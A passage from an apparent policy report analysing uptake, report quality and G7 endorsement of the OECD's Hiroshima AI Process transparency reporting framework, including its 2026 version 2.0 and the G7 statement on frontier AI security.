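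French organisations supplied much of the growth. None had reported under version 1, but nine of the 31 organisations listed in October were French, more than from any other country. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, so a push by the host government may explain the increase. A presidency is evidently not enough by itself, since no Italian organisation has been listed even though Italy led the work on the framework in 2024. No British organisation has been listed either.

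Japan's outreach to other governments has had little visible effect on who reports. Of the 13 countries that joined the Friends Group between its launch and February 2026, only Israel has an organisation that has reported, AI21 Labs. Infosys is the only organisation from a developing country to report, and its home country, India, was a founding member. No organisation in Southeast Asia or Africa has reported. This is partly because few companies there develop advanced AI. But that explanation is weaker than it was in 2025, because version 2.0 of the reporting framework is also open to companies that only use advanced AI.

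### Pledges and published reports

Thirteen companies had made a first round of pledges to report when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve had reported by the end of April 2025, less than three months after the opening, and Amazon's report appeared at the end of October.

The second round has gone more slowly. When version 2.0 opened, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, and MIC put the number at 57. At least 20 organisations on the list of pledges, or about 35%, had reports published on 2 October, four months later. The four reports published in November all came from organisations not on the list.

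The two rounds are not quite comparable, because most of the 13 companies in the first were large and had staff to do the work, while the second list contains many small firms. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando have also yet to report under version 2.0. The pledges were also a poor guide to who would report, since about ten of the 31 reports came from organisations that had not been on the list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi.

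The pledges had no due date, so no organisation has broken one yet. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. It now says that reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will inform a forthcoming analysis, which gives the remaining organisations a few more weeks.

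## What the reports are worth and who uses them

### The OECD's reading of the first 20 reports

The coming analysis will be the OECD's second. The first, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), examined 20 reports from the opening round and offered "preliminary insights". The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the main findings for a wider audience.

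To assess risk, organisations combine measurements with expert judgement, and many use red-teaming or AI tools to test their systems. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tend to focus on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced evaluation methods.

The OECD says less about outside testing, and its discussion of red-teaming does not separate outside tests from companies' own. It says organisations commonly work with universities and governments, and less often with civil society. It also found incident response plans, cooperation within industries and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures".

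Content marking is the weakest area. Most organisations tell users about AI through their policies and product design. Larger firms are trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools, but few organisations have adopted them. Some of the 20 organisations may produce nothing that needs a mark. Even so, this is probably the most credible finding, because companies have little reason to understate what they do.

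The other findings need more caution. The 20 organisations volunteered, nobody checked their answers, and the OECD was assessing a framework it runs. Its summary uses words such as "many" and "most" without numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "many" means eight organisations or 18. It also describes investment in safety as growing, although there was no earlier round to compare with. When it announced the paper, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the reports are evidence only that developers say they are doing so.

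### A wider study, with a survey and interviews

In a January 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen and colleagues also consulted people who had not filed a report. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed the framework's designers, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They do not say how many people they interviewed.

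Researchers were the largest group in the survey. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they probably follow AI policy more closely than the typical buyer of an AI product, who may well never have heard of the framework. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings, and many of the findings are critical.

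The best-documented benefits are internal. Filling in the questionnaire gave companies a reason to gather scattered policies, find gaps and settle who was responsible for what. Reporting organisations told the OECD much the same, and several had not expected the exercise to improve communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, as it did. MIC's *Reporting Framework* page cites these benefits as evidence of the framework's value. A company could have gained all of them by completing the questionnaire privately, so they do little to justify publishing the answers.

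Comparing companies is much harder. According to Bogen and colleagues, 13 of the 24 organisations described practices across the whole company, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote mostly as developers, six wrote mostly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third linked heavily to other web pages. Companies can edit those pages after filing, so the links in a 2025 report may no longer lead to what the company was describing at the time.

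Bogen and colleagues also found the answers hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether the programmes worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without prompting it to explain how. On privacy, for example, companies typically replied that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data.

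It was also unclear who the reports were for. A corporate customer might want test results and known limitations, a regulator might want to know who can halt a release, and a member of the public might want a page in plain language. Companies also reported for different reasons. The OECD's summary mentions signalling support for international norms, preparing for regulation and reassuring clients.

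Reporting organisations strongly oppose any ranking of the reports. Bogen and colleagues recount that University of Tokyo researchers met objections when they proposed a scoring system. The researchers had interviewed 11 reporting organisations, mostly Japanese companies but including four American ones. According to the OECD's summary, the companies argue that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage participation. Their concern is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the reports, since a company that admitted its failures could rank below one that hid them. But customers also rank suppliers when they compare them, and the G7 wanted comparable assessments from the start.

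### Comparing answers on one topic

Anthropic, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the South Korean school Fayston published their first reports within two weeks of one another in April 2025, and all answered the same questions on how they govern AI risk. Bogen and colleagues describe how the answers varied by type of organisation. The table is based on their account, and an individual report may differ from the pattern for its type.

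| Type of organisation | Typical answer on governance | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of foundation models, such as Anthropic | Formal frameworks and procedures, often with links to the company's own policies and model documentation | How the policies work in practice |
| Telecoms operators, such as KDDI | Ethics committees, security rules and legal review, as part of company-wide risk management | How the company deals with risks particular to AI |
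| Smaller developers | Little on governance and more on technical strengths such as testing | Who makes the final decision about a risky system |

Fayston does not fit any of these types well. It is closest to the smaller developers, but as a school it has different risks and answers to different people.

Readers can compare some basic facts about structure, such as whether an organisation has an ethics committee and whether it oversees AI separately or along with its other risks, which might help someone choosing a supplier. But they cannot tell which committee is more effective without knowing how many projects each has reviewed, how many it has rejected, and whether management can overrule it. A longer answer is not necessarily better, because a school that uses AI in lessons might need only a few sentences, while a company that trains models for millions of users might need more than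 20 pages.

Bogen and colleagues noticed that the foundation model developers, which have the most staff for this work and face the most scrutiny, sometimes gave less detail than others. Some gave short, uniform answers and referred readers to documents they had already published. This saves the companies work and may lead a patient reader to better information, but readers must then make for themselves the comparison that the framework was supposed to provide.

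### What version 2.0 fixed

The changes in version 2.0 match several of Bogen and colleagues' recommendations. Reporting organisations had already asked the OECD for simpler formats and for questions suited to their roles, so Bogen and colleagues cannot be given all the credit. The table shows the status of the main recommendations as of late November 2026.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
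| Mix structured and open questions | Met, with tick boxes and space for descriptions |
| Distinguish organisations by role and size | Mostly met, though the question on size is optional |
| Let readers filter reports by role, size or topic | Not met on the public list, which offers keyword, country and reporting period |
| Show examples of good answers | Partly met by MIC's guide, which is for Japanese organisations |
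| Show which parts of a report outside auditors have checked | Unconfirmed, and the OECD still does not verify reports itself |
| Let organisations in every Friends Group country report | Unconfirmed |
| Consider reports in public purchasing and funding | No G7 commitment |

The OECD has thus done more to make answers comparable than to make them reliable, which is harder. A new form takes companies little effort, whereas an audit costs money and might reveal something embarrassing. Small firms in particular might stop reporting if they had to pay for one. Bogen and colleagues suggested, as a cheaper first step, that organisations say whether anyone independent had reviewed any part of the report, who did so, when, and with what result. Readers could then give more weight to the reviewed parts.

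### The dispute over voluntary reporting

In the June 2025 statement in which it called for enforceable law, CAIDP described the first reports as "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability". But it demanded much more than disclosure, including bans on AI that violates human rights, a duty to shut down systems that evade human control, and standards that would let people contest AI decisions affecting their rights. A company could answer every question in the framework fully and truthfully while using a system that CAIDP wants banned. The report would give a person harmed by that system no right to compensation or correction.

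The usual reply is that laws take years to pass, and many countries have none on advanced AI. Until they do, companies can use a common set of questions to see what they ought to be doing and how others do it. The OECD argues more moderately that voluntary openness complements regulation. The two positions are partly compatible because governments could use the reports to learn which practices are feasible before making them compulsory, but they conflict if governments treat reporting as a reason to delay legislation.

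There is little evidence that reporting changes conduct. Companies say they clarified roles and found gaps, and a company that knows who is responsible for incidents will probably handle them better. But neither the OECD's summary nor Bogen and colleagues name an organisation that tested a system more thoroughly, delayed a release or fixed a fault because of the framework. Some may have done so without announcing it. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies explain how their governance had changed over time, which would provide better evidence. They also warned that companies and observers may come to see the reports as one more compliance task or public relations exercise.

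Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half had filed a report, though they knew the questions better than almost anyone. Most of the developers and deployers in the Partners' Community had filed one.

In January 2026, by Bogen and colleagues' count, organisations from 13 Friends Group countries could not report because their countries did not meet the OECD's conditions. This weakens the claim that reporting spreads good practice where there is no law. The 13 included three original members (Thailand, Laos and the United Arab Emirates) and seven countries that joined later (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and Viet Nam). The position of the other three, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, was uncertain because they belong to the EU. Japan was therefore recruiting governments to support a code whose reporting system excluded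 their companies. This helps to explain why no organisation in Southeast Asia or Africa has reported. Companies there can still read the reports and copy what they find useful, but there is no evidence yet of how many do.

Where laws exist, a report does not satisfy them. The OECD states on the public list that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company covered by the EU's AI Act must meet the Act's requirements separately, although the overlap CeSIA found suggests the company could reuse some answers from its report. It is unconfirmed whether any government outside the EU gives the reports legal weight.

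A report could still matter in court. In the United States, for example, a company that publicly misdescribes its safety testing may break the law against deceptive business practices. This encourages companies to be truthful, but also to be vague, because a general statement about "robust processes" is hard to prove false.

### Endorsement by the G7, and use

The G7 has endorsed the Hiroshima process every year since 2023. In June 2025, its leaders listed the Friends Group among the initiatives they would use to help developing countries gain access to AI. That December, in a passage quoted by CAIDP, G7 ministers noted the interest in the reporting framework's continued uptake and credited it with "facilitating user trust", without specifying which users or what they trusted.

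The G7 ministers spoke more warmly of the framework in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0. In their declaration, they commended the revised framework and called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to assessing and reporting AI risk closer together. They also welcomed the Action Plan 2026 and the growing number of developing countries in the Friends Group.

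Their claim of "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework was premature, because only six more reports had appeared since the first 19. They may have been thinking of the organisations that had pledged to report under the new version.

The ministers also planned further talks, with the OECD and an international network of bodies that test advanced AI, on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. These talks concern the methods companies use to assess risk, a wider subject than the format of their reports. Two companies might give the same answer about "risk thresholds" but set those thresholds at very different levels, and a questionnaire alone cannot fix that.

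None of this shows that G7 governments use the reports. They would be using them if, for instance, a ministry read them before buying an AI system or a regulator followed up a weak answer. The May declaration mentions guidelines for public purchasing of AI, which could easily have given reporting companies some advantage, but the ministers did not connect the two. Bogen and colleagues suggested that developers might benefit from knowing more about whether and how policymakers use their answers. Most of the evidence about who reads the reports points to other companies looking for ways to organise their own governance, the OECD, and researchers who study the framework.

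By the autumn of 2026 the G7 was paying more attention to frontier AI, the most capable models. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked with foreign counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models. According to 春夏冬's account, based on MIC's provisional Japanese translation, the statement covers risks including cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The ministers saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify these risks and share information about them and about incidents.

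For this work, the statement recommends drawing on what already exists, including the reporting framework, the network of testing bodies, an OECD working party and international standards organisations. According to 春夏冬, this gives Japan an advantage because it can bring an established framework to the discussion without having to compete over the design of a new institution. That is a reasonable reading, but recommending the framework is closer to endorsing it than to using it.

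The framework is also poorly suited to the most urgent part of the task, because the reports are meant to be annual and contain nothing confidential. A government that had just learned of a dangerous fault in a model would need private information within hours or days. It could at best learn from the reports which companies claimed to have an incident plan and whom to ask about it.

The statement also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly. That work is now divided among four groups, which cover digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and diplomacy. The ministers did not decide to create the new group, and the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

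Hisayuki Fujii, then the MIC minister, told the meeting that the Hiroshima process must respond quickly to new risks, and offered to use the Friends Group to share the G7's values around the world. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended as guests. All except Brazil belong to the Friends Group, but they took part only in the session on protecting minors online, and the G7 members and the OECD discussed frontier AI without them.
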